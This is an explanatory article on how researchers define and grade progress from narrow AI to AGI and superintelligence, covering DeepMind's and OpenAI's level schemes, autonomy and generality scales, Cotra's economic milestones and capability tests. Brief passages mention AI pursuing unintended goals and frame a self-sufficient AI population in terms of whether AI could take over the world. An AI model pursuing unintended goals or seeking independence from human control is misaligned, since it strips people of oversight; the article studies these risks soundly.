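# The Stages from Narrow AI to Artificial General Intelligence and Their Effects

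## What narrow and general AI are, and why people speak of stages

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence, such as translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. For most of the field's history, each successful system did one kind of job. The best chess programs, for example, can beat every human player but cannot add up a shopping bill. Researchers call such specialized systems narrow AI. They use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

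Narrow AI clearly exists, but people disagree about whether AGI exists yet and what would count as it, and some of today's best-known systems fit neither name well. So researchers, companies and governments divide the path from narrow AI to AGI into stages, each defined as a range of capability or effect on a stated scale. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, wanted shared definitions so that people could compare models, assess risks and give policymakers clear criteria. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that whoever sets the definition of AGI also sets when a company can announce it, and that timing can move valuations and trigger or delay regulation.

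### The basic terms

Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, used "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. "Narrow" describes a system's range, not its quality. Examples include the chess engine Stockfish and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* rates AlphaFold above all human scientists at that task.

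A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks. The most familiar kind is the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, which developers train to predict the next word in a passage of text. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser reports an argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that this task is broader than playing chess. Predicting the next word well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a model that learns to do it can respond to an open-ended range of requests.

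AGI most commonly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, which are tasks that need no body. There is no agreed example of AGI, although OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that its Astra model might be AGI or close to it.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the stage beyond AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem. AlphaFold predicts protein structures well, but it doesn't meet this definition because its abilities are too narrow.

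### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind post by Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), defines it as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejected skill as the measure and defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had.

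OpenAI's definition of AGI has the advantage of using an existing measure, since work already has a price. Morris and colleagues saw two weaknesses. Some abilities that most people would call intelligent, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. A system also produces economic value only once someone uses it, so a machine able to do most jobs might not qualify if a law or public objection kept it out of use.

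The difficulty with DeepMind's version is deciding which tasks to use and which people to compare the system with. Genewein and colleagues use the median human. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For every grade above the lowest, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. The choice of group can change whether a model passes, because a model that writes better than half of all adults may still write worse than nearly every journalist.

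Chollet worried that a program given unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge can reach a high level of skill at almost any task while remaining helpless at the next one. A test that avoids this problem has to be new to whoever takes it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes such a test, in which the test taker must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. The scoring compares the number of actions the test taker needs with a human baseline and squares the ratio, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the marks for the level.

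These definitions can rate the same system very differently. Suppose a model does nearly all office work well because its developers collected a million worked examples of each kind of task, but it needs another million for each new kind. It would probably count as AGI under DeepMind's definition, and might under OpenAI's if office work makes up enough of the economy. It would score low on Chollet's measure. A machine that learned new skills as fast as a bright ten-year-old, but so far knew only about as much, would do well by Chollet's measure and badly by the other two.

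Aguilera Briones tried something similar on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on performance but not under one based on learning efficiency. Under economic definitions the claim remained undecided, because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the details deserve some caution, but it seems right that these definitions measure different quantities and that better data on one won't settle whether a system meets the others.

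Some people go further and define AGI by its consequences. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists two such definitions: a system that generates $100 billion in profits, and one that brings 10% growth in world output. These definitions are easy to check, but they treat the effects of AI as part of its capabilities. They therefore leave no way to describe a system that can do the work years before its effects appear in the economy.

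### How the term AGI arose

The ambition to build general AI is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". AI took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and the proposal for that workshop was already ambitious. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that its topics included getting computers to use human language. The proposal said that the machines of the day might be too small and slow, but that the bigger obstacle was people's inability to write the right programs.

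Early attempts at generality fell well short. The General Problem Solver broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could handle each one. It could solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, but it learned nothing from it, and Pennachin and Goertzel judged its method too rigid for most real problems. Wang (2007) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* that mainstream researchers gradually turned to special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because they had come to see how hard the original problem was. This work produced useful programs, but a minority thought the field had given up its purpose.

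The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. He used the phrase for systems that rival the human brain and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He also expected wage labour and global markets to "evaporate" as the organising principles of the world economy, so the term has been linked to economic predictions from the start.

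Few people noticed, and others invented the phrase again a few years later. In 2001 or 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls emailing friends for ideas, and says Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's work was "weak AI". Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the idea that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

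The book came out in the mid-2000s. A workshop in 2006 drew around 40 researchers, and the group started its own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009. The group's idea of AGI was in one respect more demanding than today's, because Pennachin and Goertzel described a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Morris and colleagues, including Legg, later excluded such qualities from the definition because there is no agreed way to measure them.

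Legg later co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI made AGI part of its mission, turning a fringe term into a corporate goal. As this happened, people began to use the term more loosely. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean either superintelligence or something about consciousness.

### The three-step picture and where it fails

Popular accounts usually describe AI as advancing in stages, from narrow to general to superintelligent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical version. A narrow system performs a single function at human level or better, a general one can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can, and a superintelligent one surpasses people in virtually all domains.

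The picture is easy to remember, and it worked when every system resembled a chess engine, but it does not fit language models. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts classify ChatGPT as narrow AI, along with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. Yet a system that drafts contracts, explains physics and writes software does not have a single function in any ordinary sense.

Moving language models up a stage doesn't work well either. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the models of the time already were AGI, because generality was what mattered and they had it. Morris and colleagues replied that range is not enough without reliability, so a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not dependably correct is not yet AGI. Models have improved enormously since that exchange, but their abilities remain uneven, a pattern often called jaggedness. Morris, Altman and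 colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe leading models that perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail at some that most people find simple.

The unevenness also extends to individual questions. A model can answer one correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same, which is the main subject of *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). This makes progress hard to judge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a system that beats people in 80% of domains, which may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

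Superhuman ability can also come before general ability, contrary to the order of the staircase. AlphaFold is superhuman but narrow, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because current models are. There is also little reason to think that machines will pause at human level. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, guided by a theoretical score that averages a system's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. Nobody can run that test, but on such a scale human level is one point among many, and people choose where to draw the boundaries between stages.

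### Generality, performance and autonomy

The stages of AI are less confusing when described along three separate dimensions instead of a single scale. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does a given task, usually compared with skilled people. Autonomy is how much it does without human direction or checking.

A pocket calculator's performance is superhuman, since it adds up the year's receipts faster and more accurately than any accountant, but it has almost no generality and does nothing until someone presses a key. A standing order at the bank is just as limited, but it is autonomous and can pay the tax bill in instalments for years unattended. A chatbot is more general than either. It can explain a deduction, read a photographed receipt and draft a letter to the tax office, though it may get a rule wrong, and the person still has to ask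 each question and do the filing.

If the family gives the model behind that chatbot access to their email and bank account and tells it to get the return done, it becomes an agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools. It can collect the statements, fill in the form and submit it. It is no better at tax law than before, but if it gets the rule wrong, the mistake now goes to the tax office instead of appearing on a screen where someone might catch it. More autonomy can thus make a system more useful and its errors more serious without making it any better at the task.

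Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must be autonomous to qualify. OpenAI's charter requires autonomy. Dragan and colleagues write of AGI "integrated with agentic capabilities", as though those capabilities were an addition. Morris and colleagues grade systems on performance and generality, and treat autonomy separately, as a choice people make when deploying them.

### Why economists divide jobs into tasks

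Economists study AI's effect on jobs, which these dimensions don't measure directly, by treating each job as a bundle of tasks. They do this because a machine takes over particular tasks and seldom a whole occupation at once. For each task, they can then ask whether a machine can do it, how much that would cost, and how far the rest of the job depends on it.

In an invented example, an accountant who prepares tax returns works 40 hours a week, spending 16 on entering data, 12 on applying the rules, 8 on talking to clients, and 4 on checking and signing. Software that handles all the data entry cuts her work to 24 hours. If the number of returns stays the same, her firm needs three accountants for every five it had. If the same software makes returns cheaper and that brings in two-thirds more clients, the firm still needs all five, though they spend their days differently. If the law requires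 a qualified person's signature, at least that part of the job stays human however capable the software becomes.

Uneven ability makes this way of thinking even more useful, since an uneven model is likely to take over some tasks in many jobs but every task in very few. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* cites two field experiments that fit this expectation. In one, an AI assistant raised the average productivity of customer-support staff, but the gain varied considerably with the worker and the type of problem. In the other, AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Both studies used early models, and the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm has moved a long way since. Where people cannot tell in advance which kind of task they have, someone has to check the output, and checking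 becomes a new task in the job. Genewein and colleagues expect that tasks which still need people could become bottlenecks for the economy, and that this would increase the pressure to automate them too.

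## The main scales of progress from narrow to general AI

Published scales of AI progress fall into three families. Capability scales grade what a system can do and how well. Independence scales grade how far an activity could carry on without people. Impact scales grade how much AI changes or could change society. A system can rank at the top of one scale and near the bottom of another, so people who agree on all the facts about AI can still disagree about how advanced it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions.

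### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a capability scale modeled on the levels of driving automation, which run from a car with no automation to one that needs no driver. The scale is a grid whose rows are six levels of performance. Its columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The examples below come from the January 2024 version.

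| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
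| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this cell is ASI) |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. The chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks, so their overall rating was Emerging. Morris and colleagues wanted developers to publish, with each model, its levels on different tasks, because the overall rating does not show these differences.

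Several rival definitions of AGI also fit on the grid. The claim by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that the models of 2023 were already AGI fits the Emerging row. Most other definitions, including Legg's, fit Competent, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits Virtuoso. The grid clarifies much of the argument about whether AGI exists by turning it into an argument about which row should count as AGI.

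A system's rating can differ from the performance users get from it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produced better pictures than most people can draw, but not as Virtuoso, because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. Most users could not write the prompts needed for its best work, so in practice it may only have been Competent. The rating is based on what a system can do because Morris and colleagues did not want what counts as AGI to depend on legal or social obstacles. But they also cited DALL-E 2 as a reason for tests that measure performance in actual use.

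The scale's biggest gap is the lack of a test. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that make a system general, and they declined to set the share it must pass, though they expected it to be very high but probably below 100 percent. They did say that a claim can be rejected by finding several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, which makes a rating much easier to refute than to establish. Aguilera Briones adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no agreed procedure for revising the scale, which leaves revisions to the laboratory that wrote it and also builds the systems. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, offered their 2026 framework as a way to supply the missing measurements.

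### Autonomy as a separate scale

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate six-level scale, which describes how people and a system divide the work. For each level, they guessed which capabilities would make that division likely to succeed and named some risks it would bring.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that makes it likely | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
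| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | – | – |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Grammar checking | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when someone asks | Summarizing documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment |
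| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | Personal assistants | Virtuoso AGI or ASI | AI pursuing unintended goals |

More capable systems make higher autonomy possible, but people may still prefer less of it. Even once cars can drive themselves everywhere, people learning to drive will need one that can't. In the table, a narrow system also needs a higher rating than a general one to fill the same role, because general systems are uneven. A system that is only Emerging overall will probably be Competent or even Expert at some tasks, and people can use it for those.

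Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, points out that these levels describe how people choose to deploy a system, not whether it would start anything by itself. Presgraves rated six products and found that the three task agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, did nothing in idle periods beyond what users had scheduled. Those ratings deserve little weight, since Presgraves worked alone, relied mostly on documentation and had developed the product that scored highest. The distinction is still sound, because an agent can work unsupervised for hours on an assigned task without ever starting one of its own.

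### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a different capability scale, which Bloomberg then reported. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the five levels from a document that Bloomberg reproduced, and other reports add some detail:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners solve problems at a human level. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reports the standard as basic problem-solving at the level of someone with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
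3. Agents can take actions. According to PYMNTS, this means spending several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators can aid in invention.
5. Organizations can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI put itself at Level 1, close to Level 2. Quartz reported that executives could still change the scale after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

Goldman noticed that neither AGI nor ASI appears on the list. This mattered commercially because at the time OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Axios worried that OpenAI had just replaced one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as "artificial general intelligence".

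Another difficulty is that the scale measures different things at different levels. Reasoners differ from chatbots in performance, agents differ from reasoners mainly in autonomy, and innovators differ from agents in the kind of task they do. The definition of "agent" is also unsettled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which has no minimum duration. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and choice of tools. A program that picks its own tools and finishes in five minutes would meet Anthropic's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's Level 3.

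### Generality as a matter of degree

DeepMind's grid has only two columns, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) objects that generality comes in degrees, and that predicting a system's impact requires knowing the degree. It proposes six levels. A G.0 system has no ability in any domain, and a G.1 system has a single speciality, such as one game. A G.2 system masters a group of closely related tasks, such as board games. G.3 covers several domains that call on different mental abilities, G.4 covers most domains of human cognitive work, and G.5 covers all of them.

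Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy (A), efficacy (E) and goal complexity (GC). Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so control over a simulated game counts for less than the same control over a road. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim, through goals that the system must break into many competing subgoals, to goals it sets for itself. The four grades together make a profile, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up four such profiles.

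| System | Generality (G) | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Efficacy (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These four systems don't fall into a single order from least to most advanced. The Waymo car is more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less general. AlphaGo has the same autonomy grade as Claude and the lowest generality grade of the four. The grades are the two researchers' judgements, and some are rather coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both graded G.3, although Claude could operate a computer and ChatGPT-3.5 could only produce text.

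An agent's profile can also change while the underlying model stays the same. If a developer gives a chatbot access to a browser and a company's payment system, its efficacy rises at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore suggest reassessing an agent for each deployment. This takes more work than grading a model once, but it probably better reflects how the risks arise.

### How high to set the bar for superintelligence

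On DeepMind's original grid, a general system is an ASI when it outperforms every individual human across a wide range of tasks. Genewein and colleagues instead compare an ASI with organised groups of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem. A group of 20,000 experts would do 200,000 years of skilled work in that time, and the ASI would have to do better in about one year. The researchers chose groups partly to avoid deciding what counts as a single system, because one ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

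This leaves a wide gap between their AGI, which matches the median person, and their ASI. A machine that performed at expert level in every field, but never above it, would fall in this gap. Genewein and colleagues accept that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, but they don't name it. OpenAI's Level 5 might also fall in the gap, since doing the work of an ordinary firm is much easier than outdoing an entire research field.

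They also considered a definition they call human obsolescence. Under it, a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to the results. They thought this standard could be considerably harder to meet, since people working with AI might keep improving the results long after the AI had overtaken them. They also thought the name could mislead, because someone still has to direct a superintelligence toward results that people find worthwhile.

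### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses a similar idea to grade whole sectors of the economy. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three milestones by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working. The definitions compare the output of people and machines together, of machines alone, and of people alone. The figures in the last column are invented examples in which people and machines together produce 100.

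| Milestone | Condition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone produce something | Machines alone 5, people alone 40 |
| Parity | Machines alone produce more than people alone | Machines alone 50, people alone 30 |
| Supremacy | Machines alone produce more than people and machines together | Machines alone 104, people alone 10 |

Farming has not reached adequacy, the lowest level on Cotra's scale. She estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants. But without farmers to run the machines, output would fall by 100%. A sector can therefore depend heavily on machines without reaching adequacy.

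Chess is her example of supremacy. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would now use computers alone. A person paired with a chess engine can still draw against another engine, but only by accepting every move the engine suggests, so the person just adds cost.

At parity, people would still be better than AI at many important parts of the work, and losing them would hurt, though less than losing the AI. Cotra's own definition of "full automation" of AI research is somewhat stricter than parity: the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She admits the figure is arbitrary.

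Two sectors matter most to her. AI research is the work of designing better systems, and AI production is everything needed to build and run them, including chip factories, the makers of their equipment, and power plants. Each sector has three milestones. She expects AI to reach each one first in research, because production also requires robots and a wide range of physical skills. Once AI reaches supremacy in production, she argues, people would be worse than useless at contributing to any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, from mining ore to launching a rocket.

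Cotra wrote in 2026 that AI agents were probably not yet adequate at AI research. She thought that if they replaced all the human researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She would not have been shocked to be wrong, though, because agents could already run for long periods, direct other agents and leave them notes. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in May that AI had automated writing and checking code, a major component of AI research, and was speeding up the people involved. The two views are compatible, because agents that speed up human researchers may still be unable to sustain progress without them.

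A weakness of Cotra's scale is that no company will hand its research over to AI agents while people do it much better, so the milestone of agents becoming barely adequate at research could pass unnoticed. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests weaker milestones that may be more useful to policymakers, such as how many people a population of AI systems needs to keep it going, and whether those people must be specialists or could just follow the AI's instructions. These look easier to estimate from ordinary business records.

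In a January 2026 post, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a related milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the factories, robots and power supply they rely on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Reaching this milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run power plants would not be self-sufficient if people had never let it do so. Unlike Morris and colleagues, who deliberately excluded deployment from their levels, Cotra includes it because she wants to know whether AI could take over the world, which depends partly on what it already controls.

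### Levels of transformative AI

The third family defines levels by AI's effects, without reference to human ability. Earlier writers had used the term "transformative AI" both for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution and for AI that causes much smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) divides the term into three levels.

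All three levels require change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it, whatever its knowledge and resources. Getting rid of electricity, for example, would now cause a catastrophic number of deaths. Even small changes can meet this condition, since the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, has also proved almost impossible to replace. So the levels also depend on how many parts of life a change affects and how extreme it is.

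Narrowly transformative AI could permanently change one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical comparison is nuclear weapons, which changed relations between great powers but not most people's daily work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought wider use of existing AI could already do this, through mass surveillance or swarms of armed drones.

Transformative AI could change most of the important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of such a change would be a rise in productivity across the economy.

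Radically transformative AI could change measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, which no single technology has done since. Charted over four thousand years, average world output and military capacity both turn steeply upward around the industrial revolution.

AI could reach even the top level of an impact scale without AGI. If many fairly narrow systems could together do most economically relevant tasks, the effect on society might be the same as if one general system did them all. This is a good reason to separate impact scales from capability scales.

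The levels describe a technology's potential effects, because nobody can be certain in advance what it will do. People can therefore use the levels before the effects arrive, but the ratings are hard to check, since an AI system could keep its rating for decades while little happened. The boundaries between levels are also uncertain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that AI surveillance could help make authoritarian rule permanent, which would be a much broader change than their lowest level suggests.

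### A chess engine and an agent on three scales

The chess engine Stockfish has the highest rating in the narrow column of DeepMind's grid. On Cotra's scale, programs like it have reached supremacy in chess. Stockfish probably does not reach the lowest level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, because although it has changed how people prepare for tournaments, perhaps for good, chess is a much smaller part of life than warfare or education.

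A coding agent of late 2026 makes a good comparison. Genewein and colleagues mention that such agents translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The model behind such an agent can also explain a contract or plan a trip, so it belongs in DeepMind's general column. It is Expert or better at a good deal of programming and clearly past Emerging overall. Whether it counts as Competent is debatable, because that depends on which tasks are included, and Morris and colleagues did not list them.

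On Cotra's scale, the same agent is near adequacy in AI research, possibly past it given how much agents have improved during the year, but nowhere near it in farming. Its potential impact still far exceeds the chess engine's. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone named language models as a plausible route to the middle level of their scale when those models were much weaker, so there is a strong case that today's agents reach it. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and believers in a fast transition is about whether these agents could also be radically transformative.

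### Whether the stages come in order

On some scales, the order in which AI reaches the levels follows from their definitions, so it isn't evidence about how AI develops. Any system that reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks has also reached the 50th, so an Expert AGI is also a Competent one. Cotra's milestones are ordered in the same way within a sector, provided the machines help the people they work with. AI might pass two levels so quickly that nobody notices the gap, but it can't reach the higher one first.

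There is no such rule between narrow and general systems, and they did not develop in the order one might expect. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 25 years before ChatGPT. By January 2024, the narrow column of DeepMind's grid had examples at every level up to Superhuman, while the general column was empty above Emerging.

In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) based a development plan on this unevenness. They added a "broad" column between narrow and general, for systems that beat 90% of skilled adults in at least one field and perform like an unskilled person elsewhere. They thought the medical language models of 2024 were close to this. They argued that developers should first aim for expert skill in a valuable field and then expand to others, instead of waiting for every ability to improve together. Their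 next stage requires expertise in about 20% of common tasks, which they expected to cover nearly 80% of everyday situations. That estimate comes from the 80/20 rule of thumb, not from a study of work. Still, the coding agents of 2026 fit the pattern of starting with one valuable field fairly well.

AI may not reach OpenAI's levels in order either, since it can help with an invention without being able to act for days on end. AlphaFold was helping scientists make discoveries before ChatGPT existed, and it cannot hold a conversation. By 2025 an AI system had found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing, which is reasonable evidence of Level 4. Yet in January 2026 Cotra pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, was unable to run a vending machine at a profit. That is a Level 3 sort of job, which requires learning from mistakes over weeks.

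Autonomy has also come earlier than expected. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous agents to need Virtuoso AGI or better. By 2026 people were leaving agents to work alone for long stretches, although Cotra did not think the models behind them met the usual definitions of AGI. These agents may not be fully autonomous in the intended sense, which includes knowing when to consult a person, but that is itself a problem, because people let them work alone before they had shown that judgement.

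The order of AI's effects on society is even less certain. Nuclear weapons transformed one domain and did not lead directly to anything broader. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a radical change could also arrive before any smaller one had served as a warning. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes several possible sequences. In one, AI speeds up growth and research across the economy, and rapid self-improvement comes later. In another, it first changes how people find information and make decisions. Superintelligent agents might also appear suddenly, in which case a government that waited for the economic effects would prepare too late.

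## The capabilities that separate the stages and how they are tested

A rating on a capability scale is only as good as the test used to assign it, and Morris and colleagues left most of the tests for others to write. Six abilities account for much of the difference between a specialised program and a general one: breadth, learning new skills from little experience, memory that lasts from one task to the next, long independent work, reliability, and knowing one's own limits. Models of late 2026 are well ahead of narrow systems on most of these, but they are still less reliable than a pocket calculator.

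### Breadth and the uneven profile

Narrow systems lacked breadth by design. The leading models of late 2026 can do at least part of almost any desk job, and they have begun to handle other kinds of work. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 operated a simulated two-armed robot better than most of the systems that engineers had built specifically to control robots.

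Measuring breadth requires a list of what a general system should be able to do. Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, taken from research on human psychology. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

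Researchers have proposed testing a system in three steps. They first give it a large set of tasks, including some that isolate each of ten faculties, such as reasoning and learning. The tasks are kept private so that developers cannot train models on the answers, and an outside party audits them. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers calculate the share of those people the system beats on each faculty. This gives a profile of ten percentiles instead of one grade. For example, a hypothetical model might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning.

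So far this is only a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are of imaginary systems. The team also found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better tests of other faculties are public, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers.

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, had already assigned points to a similar list. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult and bases its list on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

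GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. Both models are now well out of date, but the pattern in their scores is still interesting. As Aguilera Briones notes, the scores were high on tasks that depend on dense knowledge and very low on basic functions such as storing long-term memories, where GPT-5 scored zero.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, has built a third instrument, intended for governments. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales for human abilities, including language, social interaction and physical skills. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding pages in a Google search, and Level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. Experts place AI at the highest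 level where its performance is robust and reliable, using formal tests where they exist and their own judgement otherwise.

The published ratings date from November 2024, so they are of little use for judging today's models. The scales should remain valid longer, because human ability changes slowly, whereas AI developers can reach top scores on an ordinary benchmark within months.

The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a mark of human-level general intelligence. However, the ratings describe the state of the art across the whole field, and no single system has to have every ability. Taken literally, nine specialized systems could together meet this standard without any of them being general.

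### How the scoring rule can decide the stage

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how evaluators combine its scores across domains. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. Its mean is (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82, so it qualifies if AGI requires a mean of 80, but it falls far short if AGI requires at least 50 in every domain.

A second model that scores 75 in all ten domains would fail the rule based on the mean and pass the rule based on the minimum, so the two rules disagree about which model is more advanced. One compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. It gives the first model about 72, because a single very low score reduces the geometric mean more than the ordinary mean.

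Hendrycks and his co-authors add up the points, which is how GPT-5 could score 57 with a zero in one domain. They put AGI at 100, where the mean and the minimum are equal, so their choice of rule affects only how close a system seems to be to AGI. Burnell and colleagues lean toward the minimum because they expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

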